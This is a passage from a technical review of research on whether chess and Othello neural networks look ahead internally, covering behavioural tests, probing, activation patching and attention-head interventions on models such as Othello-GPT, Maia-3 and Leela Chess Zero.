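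Ruoss and colleagues conclude that large transformers can learn an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm. Their results show that the network approximates the algorithm's output, which is a weaker claim. Suppose Stockfish examines thousands of lines and finds that an attack on the king wins by force. A network could predict the label by following a few forcing moves internally, or by combining facts about the current board, such as how many pieces attack the king, which squares it can escape to and which defenders cannot move. Such facts also apply to new positions. Similarly, the transformers that learned coordinates for a grid gave correct answers about unseen pairs of vertices without following any path.

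A network solving a long puzzle sees the actual board after each reply and makes a new decision. It needs good judgement at every step but never has to produce the whole line in advance, so solving the puzzle does not show whether it plans internally.

### Depth, search time and the choice of label

If the network carried out a search layer by layer, extra layers should let it look further ahead. Ruoss and colleagues tested this with small networks with equal numbers of parameters. The networks solved 54.7 percent of puzzles with two layers, 40.5 percent with four, 79.5 percent with eight, 81.3 percent with sixteen and 79.5 percent with thirty-two. The researchers conclude that depth matters up to about 16 layers. The dip at four layers suggests that a single training run can go badly wrong. With only 1,000 puzzles, the last three scores are too close to rank.

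The levelling off is some evidence against the idea that networks keep looking further ahead as layers are added. But a deeper network with the same number of parameters has narrower layers, which could cancel out a benefit from looking further ahead. The network with 270 million parameters has the same width as the one with 136 million and twice as many layers, but its rating is only 40 points higher. Both results are consistent with a short look-ahead that fits into eight layers, but also with pattern knowledge, since a network also needs several layers to work out attacks, pins and defences.

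Labels from longer searches did not help. When Stockfish had half a second per move instead of 50 milliseconds, a small network's puzzle score went from 84.0 to 83.3 percent. The extra search presumably made the labels more accurate, but the network did not play better. The variety of positions mattered far more. When the training data repeated positions as often as they occur in real games, so that common openings kept recurring, the puzzle score fell from 83.3 to 49.9 percent. A learned evaluation would need this broad coverage, but a learned search procedure might need it too.

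When trained on the same million games, the network that learned from action values solved 83.3 percent of puzzles, compared with 77.5 percent for the one that learned from state values and 65.7 percent for the one that learned from best moves. The gap may not be due to the label alone, because each position has about thirty legal moves, which gave the action-value network about thirty times as much data. The team therefore repeated the comparison with 40 million examples for each network and had the three play each other.

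| Label | Relative rating, same games | Relative rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Action value | +492 | +252 |
| State value | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 0 | 0 |

With equal training data, the action-value network played as well as the state-value network, even though it had to compute the result of each move itself. Applying one move internally therefore seems to have little effect on playing strength.

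The best-move network stayed about 250 points behind. Ruoss and colleagues attribute this mainly to its labels, which contain no information about how good the other moves are. The value networks also benefit from a one-move search, in which the network runs about thirty times per decision and a program compares the results, whereas the best-move network runs once. Leela's policy learned from visit counts, which cover many moves, so its results allow a rough check of how much the search matters. Choosing by value instead of policy raised Leela's rating by 126 points. The search therefore probably accounts for part of the 250 points, and the poorer labels for much of the rest.

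### Won positions and blunders

The networks sometimes fail to finish a won game. In one game against a person, the smallest transformer could have forced mate in three with a knight check on h6, but it gave a different check that led to mate in five. It has no memory of its earlier moves, so it can keep switching between winning plans and sometimes draws or even loses.

The labels alone could have caused this apparent failure to plan. Every forced mate has a value of 100 percent, and the top bin also includes any advantage of more than about thirteen pawns. Even a network that calculated both mates perfectly would therefore have no basis for choosing the faster one. To prevent aimless play in real games, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move whenever all of a network's top five moves scored above 99 percent and Stockfish agreed that they were winning. The playing results therefore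 include some search by Stockfish in positions that were already won.

Strong human players who reviewed the network's games found that a single tactical mistake explained most of its losses to bots. In one game, the network was playing Black and captured a pawn on h3 with its bishop. White then advanced a pawn from g3 to g4, which opened the queen's line to the bishop and cut off the bishop's retreat. Looking one move past the capture would have revealed the problem. In another game, the network captured a knight on b4 with its rook and evaluated the position as better for Black. Stockfish evaluated it as better for White, and by its next turn the network did too. Applying the network's own evaluation to the position two moves ahead would have shown this before the capture.

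These examples show that the network does not reliably look even two moves ahead. It may still do so in some positions, since a network that looks ahead at only some replies would also miss others.

### Unfamiliar boards

A network that relies on patterns should lose more strength on unfamiliar boards than an engine that searches. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. Its rating against bots fell from 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539.

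Mészáros and colleagues tested this more thoroughly. They trained a 270-million-parameter network on ChessBench's best-move labels, which came from Stockfish 16, and graded its moves with the newer Stockfish 17. The training data excluded positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, because one side has more pieces of one kind than it started with or has two bishops on squares of the same colour.

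| Test positions | Legal moves (%) | Matches Stockfish's first choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Too many pieces of one kind | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 |

The network followed the rules of chess well on the unfamiliar puzzles. Its four illegal moves all involved pinned pieces, which may not move because that would expose their own king to capture. Checking for a pin requires some account of the position after the move, and the network failed in only 4 of 342 puzzles with a pinned piece. It could detect pins by looking one move ahead or by recognising a king, a piece and an attacker on one line.

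The quality of the moves is harder to judge. The network did almost as well on the unfamiliar puzzles as on ordinary ones, which a collection of narrow patterns would not achieve. It agreed with Stockfish much less often on the other boards, but many of them offer several good moves. For example, nearly any move might win with fifteen white knights against a lone king, so a move that differs from Stockfish's isn't necessarily a mistake.

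Complete games avoid this problem. The network's tournament rating was 214 points above that of a weakened Stockfish (skill level 1 out of 20) in ordinary chess, but 24 points below it in Chess960. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so the network's difficulty was not confined to the starting position. On Lichess, though, where the network faced people as well as bots, its rating was about the same in both games (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches the same way in both games, while people rely on patterns and memorized openings and, like the network, lose some of that advantage in Chess960.

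This is the best behavioural evidence in these studies that the network relies heavily on learned patterns. It is not conclusive, because a network that looks ahead would still have to evaluate the positions it reaches, and those evaluations could be less accurate on unfamiliar boards.

### Building the board into the network

Ruoss and colleagues' transformers read the board as a line of text and have to learn from the data which squares are neighbours. Monroe, Chalmers and the Leela project designed a transformer for the geometry of chess, called Chessformer. Its input has one token for each of the 64 squares. In the version that Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe, the attention that square i pays to square j depends on

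eᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + Bᵢⱼ,

where qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors computed from what the network represents at the two squares, and d is their length. The added term, Bᵢⱼ, comes from a compressed summary of the whole board and can change with the position. In one example, the first term picks out important pieces and the second picks out squares a rook's move away from a white rook. Together they direct the rook's attention to a pinned knight.

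In tests, small networks with this design were rated 83 points higher than those with a standard way of encoding position. In the 2024 version, Monroe and Chalmers found that a better encoding raised accuracy at predicting the engine's move by 1.8 percentage points, more than they would expect from doubling the network's size.

| Network and method | Rating | Puzzles solved (%) | Billions of operations per move |
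|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, policy | 2374 | 93.5 | 7.6 |
| Chessformer, value | 2466 | 97.2 | 152 |
| Largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | 2299 | 94.2 | 427 |

Chessformer was also trained differently, on Leela's search visit counts and game results instead of Stockfish's values, and its input includes the previous seven positions as well as the current one. The table therefore can't isolate how much of the lead comes from the design, but it shows that a network can play at this level in a single pass, without a program comparing the positions after each move. This makes chess networks of this family better suited to testing for internal look-ahead, and most of the causal studies use one.

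Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve a Chessformer by having it play against itself without search. After about two thousand training steps, it solved 81 percent of their mate-in-four puzzles, up from 77 percent, and played at least as well as before. In the newly solved puzzles, the original network had already ranked the winning move second or third, and it had never given that move a probability below about 5 percent. So the training seems to have reordered moves that the network already ranked highly, with no sign that it taught the network to calculate further ahead.

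### Training on future positions

Engine labels don't show a network what happens after the best move. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds this information by training a model, DiffuSearch, to predict the best move together with the next few positions and moves. Stockfish supplies the moves for both sides. In one training example from an opening, the target moves are White's pawn to d4, Black's capture on d4, White's recapture with a knight, and a knight move by Black. The target also includes the position after each of the first three moves.

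DiffuSearch generates this sequence by diffusion, a method that fills in all parts of a sequence together over several rounds. During training, a program hides a random share of the tokens after the current board, and the model learns to restore them. Its attention runs in both directions, so the first move can depend on the predicted consequences. An ordinary language model would write the sequence from left to right and so commit to its move before predicting them.

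During play, every token after the current board starts out hidden. The model makes 20 passes, predicting the whole sequence each time, and the program then hides the tokens the model is least confident about. It hides 95 percent of the sequence after the first pass, 90 percent after the second, and so on. When the sequence is complete, DiffuSearch plays the first move in it.

Ye and colleagues call this implicit search. In this report's terms, it is closer to look-ahead in generated tokens, because the network passes its predicted future from one run to the next as text. Each training example contains a single line of play, so the data includes no examples of comparing lines.

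They trained small models on 10,000 or 100,000 games and compared DiffuSearch with networks trained on the labels used by Ruoss and colleagues.

| Player | Rating, 10,000 games | Rating, 100,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| Best-move network | 1075 | 1467 |
| State-value network | 1028 | 1078 |
| Action-value network | 1294 | 1521 |
| Monte Carlo tree search, 100 simulations | 1186 | 1469 |
| DiffuSearch | 1728 | 1995 |

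With 10,000 games, DiffuSearch was 542 points stronger than the tree search, but this tree search was unusually weak. It used the best-move and state-value networks, and with 100,000 games it was only two points stronger than the best-move network alone. By contrast, AlphaZero's search adds almost 700 points to its policy. The 542-point lead is therefore not evidence that predicting a future can replace a good search. DiffuSearch's 434-point lead over the action-value network is a fairer measure of its advantage.

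To find out why the predicted future helped, the team changed the futures in the training data and measured how often each model chose Stockfish's move.

| Future in the training data | Agreement with Stockfish (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1 |
| Random moves and unrelated boards | 22.7 |
| Random moves and the boards they lead to | 39.5 |
| Stockfish's moves and the boards they lead to | 41.3 |

Training on futures with random later moves gave about 90 percent of the benefit. If the model chose its move by following the best line of play, these futures should have been nearly useless. However, their first board was still correct, because it showed the position after Stockfish's recommended move. Predicting this board may simply give the network a more detailed version of the same answer and teach it how moves change the board. A network trained to predict only Stockfish's later moves, without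 the boards, reached 15.1 percent agreement, less than the network trained without a future.

Another experiment separates the effect of training on futures from the effect of predicting them during play. Ye and colleagues trained one model on futures of different lengths and then controlled how far ahead it predicted. It chose Stockfish's move 34.7 percent of the time with no predicted future, 38.1 percent with one step and 37.0 percent with three. A model trained without futures did so 23.4 percent of the time, although it also encoded token positions differently. Most of the improvement therefore appeared even when the model predicted no future. Predicting one step added 3.4 points, which suggests that the model makes some use of the next position, but predicting three steps did not help further.

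The models trained on 10,000 games predicted future boards poorly. Only 37 percent of the first predicted boards matched the move before them, and only 3 percent of the third boards did. With 100,000 games, these figures rose to 99 and 94 percent. The model trained on more games thus has accurate predictions it could use, but the tests of whether the predicted future matters all used models trained on 10,000 games.

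## Models trained only on game transcripts

A network trained only on transcripts is given lists of moves, without the positions and assessments that engine-labelled data provides, so it has to infer where the pieces are to learn to predict the next move. The moves determine the position exactly, and *Chess-World-Model* (2026) uses ten million games to test how well different networks keep track of it. A transcript model also learns to predict the moves of whoever was playing, including poor moves.

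### Othello-GPT

Much of the evidence comes from Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so its current colour may depend on much of the game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and the input did not specify how the squares were arranged. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. Of the four possible opening moves, the team then picked one and removed every training game that began with it. The error rate was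 still 0.02 percent, so the model had not simply memorized games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the network's activations. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on as few as 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about 26 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on at least 20 percent of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes trained on those labels instead of colours were up to 99.6 percent accurate.

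Both teams also showed that the network uses this representation. They edited the activations so that a probe read a different board, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. In Li and colleagues' test, the edit cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The edit worked equally well for boards that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations.

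This is good evidence that Othello-GPT tracks the present board, but not that it looks ahead. Representing later positions would not help it predict its training data, because the players chose their moves at random.

Look-ahead could be useful for predicting moves in expert games. Li and colleagues trained a second model on games from a collection of about 140,000 championship games. It made more illegal predictions than the model trained on random games (5.17 percent), and the best probe was wrong on 9.4 percent of squares. They also measured how much each square's represented state affected the predicted move. In the model trained on random games, the important squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares mattered too. The championship model may have been evaluating how good a move was, but this test doesn't show whether it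 did so by looking ahead or by recognising good positions.

### Many local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report on reverse-engineering Othello-GPT, argues that the model tracks the board by combining many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. The model has only eight layers, so it can't update the board one move at a time, which would take up to 60 sequential steps.

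One such rule applies when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied. The network then shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule gives the wrong result if B4 or C4 holds a disc of the other colour, and later layers correct the mistake. The team also counted 1,036 local disc patterns that can make a move legal. Individual neurons in three of the later layers detected about three-quarters of these almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to how far the game had progressed, which is useful because corner moves are impossible at the start and more likely near the end. The team could not rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm, and offered the collection of rules as its best guess.

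Commenters on the report questioned the contrast between rules and algorithms. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, and if a parallel machine ran them all at once, they would look like a mass of unrelated rules. A transformer also has to work from partial results, because it can't send a finished earlier board back down through its layers to help compute the current one. These strong points suggest that we should expect untidy internal rules from a fast parallel computation, whether of the present board or a future one.

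Later work supports part of the rule-based account. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from facts about the board. The trees worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The team then switched off the neurons that responded to one pattern that makes a particular move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.8 percent when a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect was specific to the pattern, but the probability usually didn't fall that far, so the network must have other ways to identify the move as legal.

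*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a 2025 write-up of a bachelor's thesis, describes how attention layers copy each square's colour from earlier moves. It presents its results as mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out the rules. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learned the board layout. This strengthens the case that such models represent the board, but does not show how they compute it.

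### A chess model that estimates its players' skill

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) extended this work to chess and to games between people. The training data was 16 million Lichess games, read one character at a time. The larger of two models had 16 layers and 50 million parameters. It made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time and scored 64 percent against the weakest setting of Stockfish 16, rated at roughly 1300. In a sample of 100 of its games, none still matched a game in the training data by the twentieth move.

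A linear probe identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares from the trained model's activations, compared with 74.7 percent from an untrained network's. Karvonen then edited the activations to erase a piece that the model was about to move, leaving the transcript unchanged. The edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5 percent to 92.0 percent.

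Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, are more sceptical. They trained 24 chess models, the best of which predicted legal moves on at least 99.75 percent of ordinary test positions. They had each model play against a program that chose whichever legal move made an illegal reply most likely. Most models made an illegal move in almost every game. A model trained on Lichess games seemed more robust, but after 60 random opening moves, the program forced an illegal move in 86 percent of games, 48 percentage points more than after openings from the training data.

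They also found that the board state decoded by a probe had little influence on the predicted move in most of their models. They placed their probes at the last layer, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Karvonen's. When Karvonen edited a single layer of the smaller, eight-layer model, editing the best middle layer gave 85.5 percent legal moves, while editing the last layer gave 42.5 percent, about the same as no edit. Both results make sense if the network uses its representation of the board in the middle layers but not in the last.

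The model also has to estimate how good the players are, because beginners and experts often choose different moves. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for an untrained network. Karvonen subtracted the average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games and added the difference to the model's activations as it played. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised its score from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. The random moves probably lowered the model's estimate of the players' skill, so it predicted weak moves to follow. The probe classified 99.4 percent of such games as low-skill, which is consistent with this explanation.

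A poor move from a transcript model is therefore weak evidence that the model could not find a better one. But the hidden ability that the added vector brought out might be better pattern knowledge, better look-ahead or both.

### Outplaying the players in the training data

A model trained to imitate weak players can play better than the best of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters on Lichess transcripts, keeping only games between players below a maximum rating. Models limited to players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when the sampling temperature was close to zero.

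Temperature controls how often a model plays less likely moves. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move with the probability it predicts for the players. At temperature τ, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one, so at a low temperature it plays the most likely move almost every time.

Suppose three players face a position with one good move and three tempting mistakes. Each player independently finds the good move half the time and otherwise makes a mistake that the other two don't make.

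| | Good move (%) | Mistake A (%) | Mistake B (%) | Mistake C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Second player | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Third player | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

A model trained on equal numbers of their games learns the average. At a temperature of 1, it finds the good move 50 percent of the time, no more often than the players do. At 0.5, the figure is

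(1/2)² / [(1/2)² + 3 × (1/6)²] = 75 percent,

and at 0.25 it is 96 percent. Over ten such positions, each player would find every good move about once in a thousand attempts, whereas a model that always played the most likely move would never miss. At no point does the model need to consider a future position. It only needs to know which move is most popular.

Zhang and colleagues prove the general version of both results. If every player contributes equally in every position, a model sampling at a temperature of 1 cannot outperform the best player. At a low temperature, it can if the most popular moves are better, on average, than the best player's. It can also do so when players have different strengths, such as one good at forks and another good at endgames.

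The gain depends on the players not all making the same mistakes. If all three players above chose mistake A 60 percent of the time and the good move 40 percent, a low temperature would make the model choose mistake A every time. The models trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass that rating, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models' training data was less diverse. In positions common enough to compare, the players' moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose. But model size could also have limited performance, since the two models that surpassed their players both levelled off at about the same rating.

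Further measurements fit the averaging explanation. When the temperature fell from 1 to 0.001, the model trained on players rated below 1000 chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6 percent of the time, up from 22.6 percent. Its estimated chance of winning rose by about two percentage points per move on average, and by more than five in some positions. This is consistent with the model mainly avoiding occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and say they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

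However, averaging explains only why the model can beat the players whose games it was trained on. Most positions after the opening occur once in the data, so there aren't several recorded moves to average. The network has to predict what many players would do in a position it has never seen, and it might do that partly by looking ahead.

### Higher skill and deeper layers

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) examined what changes inside a network when it imitates stronger players, using the 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3. Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 on human blitz games played on Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025, sampled so that every skill level was equally common. The model receives the current board, the seven previous boards and both players' ratings, so unlike Othello-GPT, it does not have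 to reconstruct the position. It predicts the human move and the result of the game in one forward pass, without search.

Litman changed only the requested rating, from 700 to 2500, and left the network's weights alone. At each rating, the experiment removed the output of each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the score of a particular move changed. The average depth of these effects is

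C = (Σ l · mₗ) / (Σ mₗ),

where l is the layer number and mₗ is the total size of the changes caused by heads in that layer. If layers 2 and 6 contributed equally and no others contributed, C would be 4. If layer 6 contributed three times as much as layer 2, C would be 5.

C rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks that attack the king and queen together, and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for similar forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. Nearly half of the increase for knights came between ratings of 700 and 1000. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same at every rating, while one head in layer 5 and one in layer 7 contributed four to eight times as much at the highest rating as at the lowest. The head in layer 5 seems to connect a valuable piece to squares from which a knight could attack both it and another piece.

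Recognising a pattern on the current board, such as a knight fork, also takes layers, so deeper processing does not necessarily mean looking further ahead. As the rating rose, even the network's scores for quiet moves and blunders came to depend on deeper layers. Litman therefore compared the solutions to several kinds of puzzle with the network's top alternative in the same position.

| Type of move | Extra shift in depth (layers) | 95% interval |
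|---|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | 0.513 | 0.480 to 0.546 |
| Mate in one | 0.154 | 0.112 to 0.196 |
| Mate in two | 0.098 | 0.053 to 0.143 |
| Mate in three | 0.115 | 0.062 to 0.164 |
| Long solution without mate | 0.097 | 0.044 to 0.145 |
| Sacrifice | 0.012 | −0.037 to 0.063 |

If the shift came from looking further ahead, it should be larger for longer mates, but the intervals for the three mate lengths overlap. It should also be large for sacrifices, which give up material for a later benefit, but there it is indistinguishable from zero. Litman notes a parallel with van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), who found that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise. The two findings can be compared only in direction, because a layer of a network does not correspond to a move on the board.

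### What human games reveal about calculation

Maia-3 also offers a rough test of how much earlier play reveals about a person's plans. A small version predicted 54.0 percent of human moves from the current board alone. Adding the seven previous positions raised this to 55.4 percent, and going back 31 positions brought no further gain. Monroe and colleagues suggest that past moves can reveal a player's plans and weaknesses. But the benefit was largest for weak players, which points more to recurring weaknesses than to long plans. Explicit search also does little to improve predictions of people's moves. An earlier model, Allie, predicted 55.7 percent of them without search and 55.9 percent with it.

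A transcript sometimes shows indirectly that a player calculated. If someone gives up a queen and forces mate three moves later, they probably saw the mate before the sacrifice. But if a player notices a threat and prevents it, the line they worked out is never played. A move played from habit can also look the same in the move list as one played after long thought. Clock times could help distinguish them, but would show only how long the player thought, not which moves they considered.

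## Evidence of look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero

Puzzle scores, play on unfamiliar boards and changes with skill are consistent with both look-ahead and pattern knowledge. Researchers have therefore intervened on the internal computations of a strong chess network to test whether its choice of move depends on later moves. Most of this work uses the Leela Chess Zero network without its usual tree search.

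### A network trained on the results of search

Jenner and colleagues studied a version of Leela's network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Each of the 64 squares has its own token, and every square can take in information from every other. After the last layer, the network scores a move using only the vectors at two squares, the one the piece leaves (the source) and the one it lands on (the target). This design suggested that the network might also store information about future moves at the squares those moves involve, so the team looked there.

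The network learned from games that an earlier Leela model played against itself using tree search. It was trained on the visit counts and game results by ordinary supervised learning. These are the records of an expert that searched, although visit counts leave out the lines of play behind each move. Monroe and colleagues found that, for newer Leela networks, the type of network that guided the search in the training games made almost no difference to playing strength, which suggests that the quality of the search matters more.

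The original network also receives the seven previous positions, so every altered board in the experiments would have needed an altered history. To avoid this, Jenner and colleagues trained the network a little further until it no longer needed the history, and it played as well as before.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

The team wanted positions in which look-ahead would probably help. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a principal variation of at least three moves. To remove the easy ones, they discarded any puzzle in which a tiny Leela network with 390,000 parameters gave more than 10 percent probability to any of the player's correct moves. The full network had to give each of those moves at least 50 percent, so that the researchers would know which line to look for inside it. The tiny network also had to give the opponent's reply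 at least 50 percent, because without an obvious reply there would be no single third move to find. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

Activation patching needs a second, "corrupted" board that closely resembles the first but has a different best move. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept those that pushed the full network's probability for the winning move below 10 percent but barely changed the tiny network's probability for it. It rejected candidates that made the position clearly better for the player, since these often just added something else to capture. Of the remaining boards, it chose the one that changed the tiny network's move probabilities least.

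In the puzzle where White sacrifices a knight on g6 and then mates with a rook on h4, the change is on h6, between the rook and Black's king, where a piece would block the mating check. The first move looks much the same on both boards, but the third move works on only one of them.

This selection excludes only the crudest rules of thumb, those that a tiny network can learn. A network almost 300 times larger could recognize much subtler patterns that the change on h6 also affects.

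### The square where the rook will land

The researchers patched one square in one layer at a time, putting activations from the corrupted board into a run on the original board. In the knight puzzle, the largest effect in the early layers comes from h6, the only square where the boards differ. In the middle layers, h4 becomes important, although it is empty and plays no part in the knight move or the pawn's reply. In the late layers, most of the effect comes from g6, where the knight lands. The effects of h6 and g6 are expected, because the input differs at h6 and the network reads the knight move's score partly from g6, so only the effect of h4 suggests look-ahead.

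The same sequence appeared on average across the puzzles. The team measured the effects in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. A move with a probability of 50 percent has log odds of zero, so a reduction of this size leaves it with

1 / (1 + e^1.88) = 13 percent.

For comparison, the researchers found the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the targets of the first and third moves. These largest effects averaged 0.55, which would lower a 50 percent probability only to 37 percent. The comparison is demanding because it sets the largest of 61 effects against the effect of a single square chosen in advance.

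The third move's target square probably matters more than other busy squares near the action, but the result doesn't show what information is represented there. The activations at h4 might represent the rook giving mate there after the pawn has left, or only the current position, in which a rook can reach h4 and the file leads towards the king.

Patching the target square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where that square differs from the first move's target. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The reply may be too obvious to need much representation, or weakening the opponent's best answer may not make the first move look worse.

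Using the network's estimate of the chance of winning instead of its choice of move gave similar results. The information on these squares therefore also affects the network's evaluation of the position, as expected given that the two outputs share nearly all of the network.

### From h4 back to g6

If the network uses the rook's mate to choose the knight move, information has to travel from h4 to g6, and only attention moves information between squares. Each of the 15 layers has 24 attention heads, and each head computes a weight from every square to every square, for a total of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head.

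When the team patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn, L12H12 (head 12 of layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the third move's target to the first move's target (h4 to g6 in the knight puzzle).

They then set only this weight to zero. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, so general damage can't explain why one of them matters so much.

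L12H12's position in layer 12 also fits the patching results, in which the third move's target becomes less important after layer 11 and the first move's target becomes more important. Sandmann and colleagues measured how well the network would play if its later layers added nothing. Its rating was 1117 after layer 11, 1356 after layer 12, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 after layer 14, the last. Playing strength therefore rises sharply from layer 12 onward, although other late computations must contribute too.

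The experiment shows that a particular route matters in a minority of puzzles. In most of the others, cutting it has an effect of less than 1.5, so the network either has other routes or doesn't depend on the information. The experiment also doesn't show what information travels along the route. A signal from h4 could be part of a calculated line of moves or part of a familiar attacking pattern.

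Lin and colleagues traced the same puzzle through a newer and larger Leela network, BT4. They approximated each of its layers with a large set of simpler features, only a few of which are active on any one square, and removed features one at a time to see which supported the knight move. A group of features for rook attacks was active on h4, and later attention features passed their information to g6. Other features recorded that Black's h7 pawn defends g6. The route from h4 to g6 therefore appears in more than one network, but this evidence comes from a single position and from features that only approximate the original layers.

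### What the rook would do on h4

Looking ahead to a move is useful only if the network also works out what the move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues noticed that many attention heads follow the movement pattern of a particular type of piece. By inspecting examples, they found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks.

The hypothesis was that the network uses these heads to work out the effects of a piece on a square it has not yet reached. In the knight puzzle, the experiment blocks all the information that the rook heads carry away from h4, except what goes to d4, the rook's present square. The network can then still connect the rook with h4, but the rook heads can't carry information to the other squares about what a rook on h4 would attack.

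The team ran this test only on puzzles with more than three moves, where the third move still has consequences to work out. The knight puzzle ends in mate on the third move, so it illustrates the procedure but isn't in the results. In 60 percent of the tested puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the information from a random square, had little effect.

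The effect therefore depends on both the square and the kind of piece, which is hard to explain if the intervention merely disrupts the network. It also appears in far more puzzles than the effect of the single weight in L12H12, but the intervention is much larger, cutting many connections in more than twenty heads. The rook heads also perform simpler functions, such as tracking what rooks currently attack, so some of the information they carry from h4 could concern pieces already on the board.

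### Reading off the third move

The last experiment tests whether the activations identify the third move. Jenner and colleagues built a probe that works like the attention calculation in L12H12. It receives the first move's target square, t₁, and gives every square y on the board a probability of being the third move's target:

P(y) ∝ exp[(U h_y) · (V h_t₁)].

Here h_y is the activation vector at square y, and U and V are learned matrices. In the knight puzzle, t₁ is g6, and the probe is right if it gives its highest score to h4. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece comes from.

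The team trained the probes on 70 percent of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. The first probe was most accurate after layer 12, where it predicted the right square 92 percent of the time. The same kind of probe reached 15 percent on a network with random weights. Guessing among 64 squares would succeed less than 2 percent of the time, so even a random network preserves some useful information about the board. The gap between the two networks shows that training the network made the third move much easier to read from it, and that the probe isn't solving the puzzles by itself.

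But all of these puzzles have an obvious reply and a third move that Leela finds when given the later board. If the same attacking patterns recur, a network could associate a position with its usual follow-up without using the follow-up to choose the first move. Jenner said in the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* that the probe alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. Removing the direction that the probe reads often harms the network's play, but random changes of similar size do as much harm. The team also did not show that editing the represented future could make the network choose a different, specified move. That would connect the probe to behaviour, as editing Othello-GPT's represented board did.

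Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, the test of the single weight and the probe on the same network and found the same patterns. The probe was 90 percent accurate on solved puzzles. The patterns also appeared in the puzzles whose correct answers the network overrides.

### Where the evidence is weaker

The probe and the interventions support each other. The probe's target is clearly a future move. The interventions show that the network uses the information they disturb, but calling that information a future move takes interpretation. Jenner and colleagues conclude that some form of look-ahead plays an important part in many tactically complex positions.

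The study followed only one line of play. It also used a small set of unusually difficult puzzles, so the results don't show how often look-ahead matters in ordinary play. Jenner told Filan that the effects are usually large where they occur, but that some of these puzzles show none. He guesses that look-ahead always runs to some extent but often makes no difference because simpler knowledge already gives the answer.

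The team also hasn't worked out the full algorithm, unlike the researchers who traced how a small transformer climbs a tree to find a path. The network might start from the attractive mate on h4 and find a move that prepares it, or start from the knight move and look for what could follow. The experiments can't distinguish between the two.

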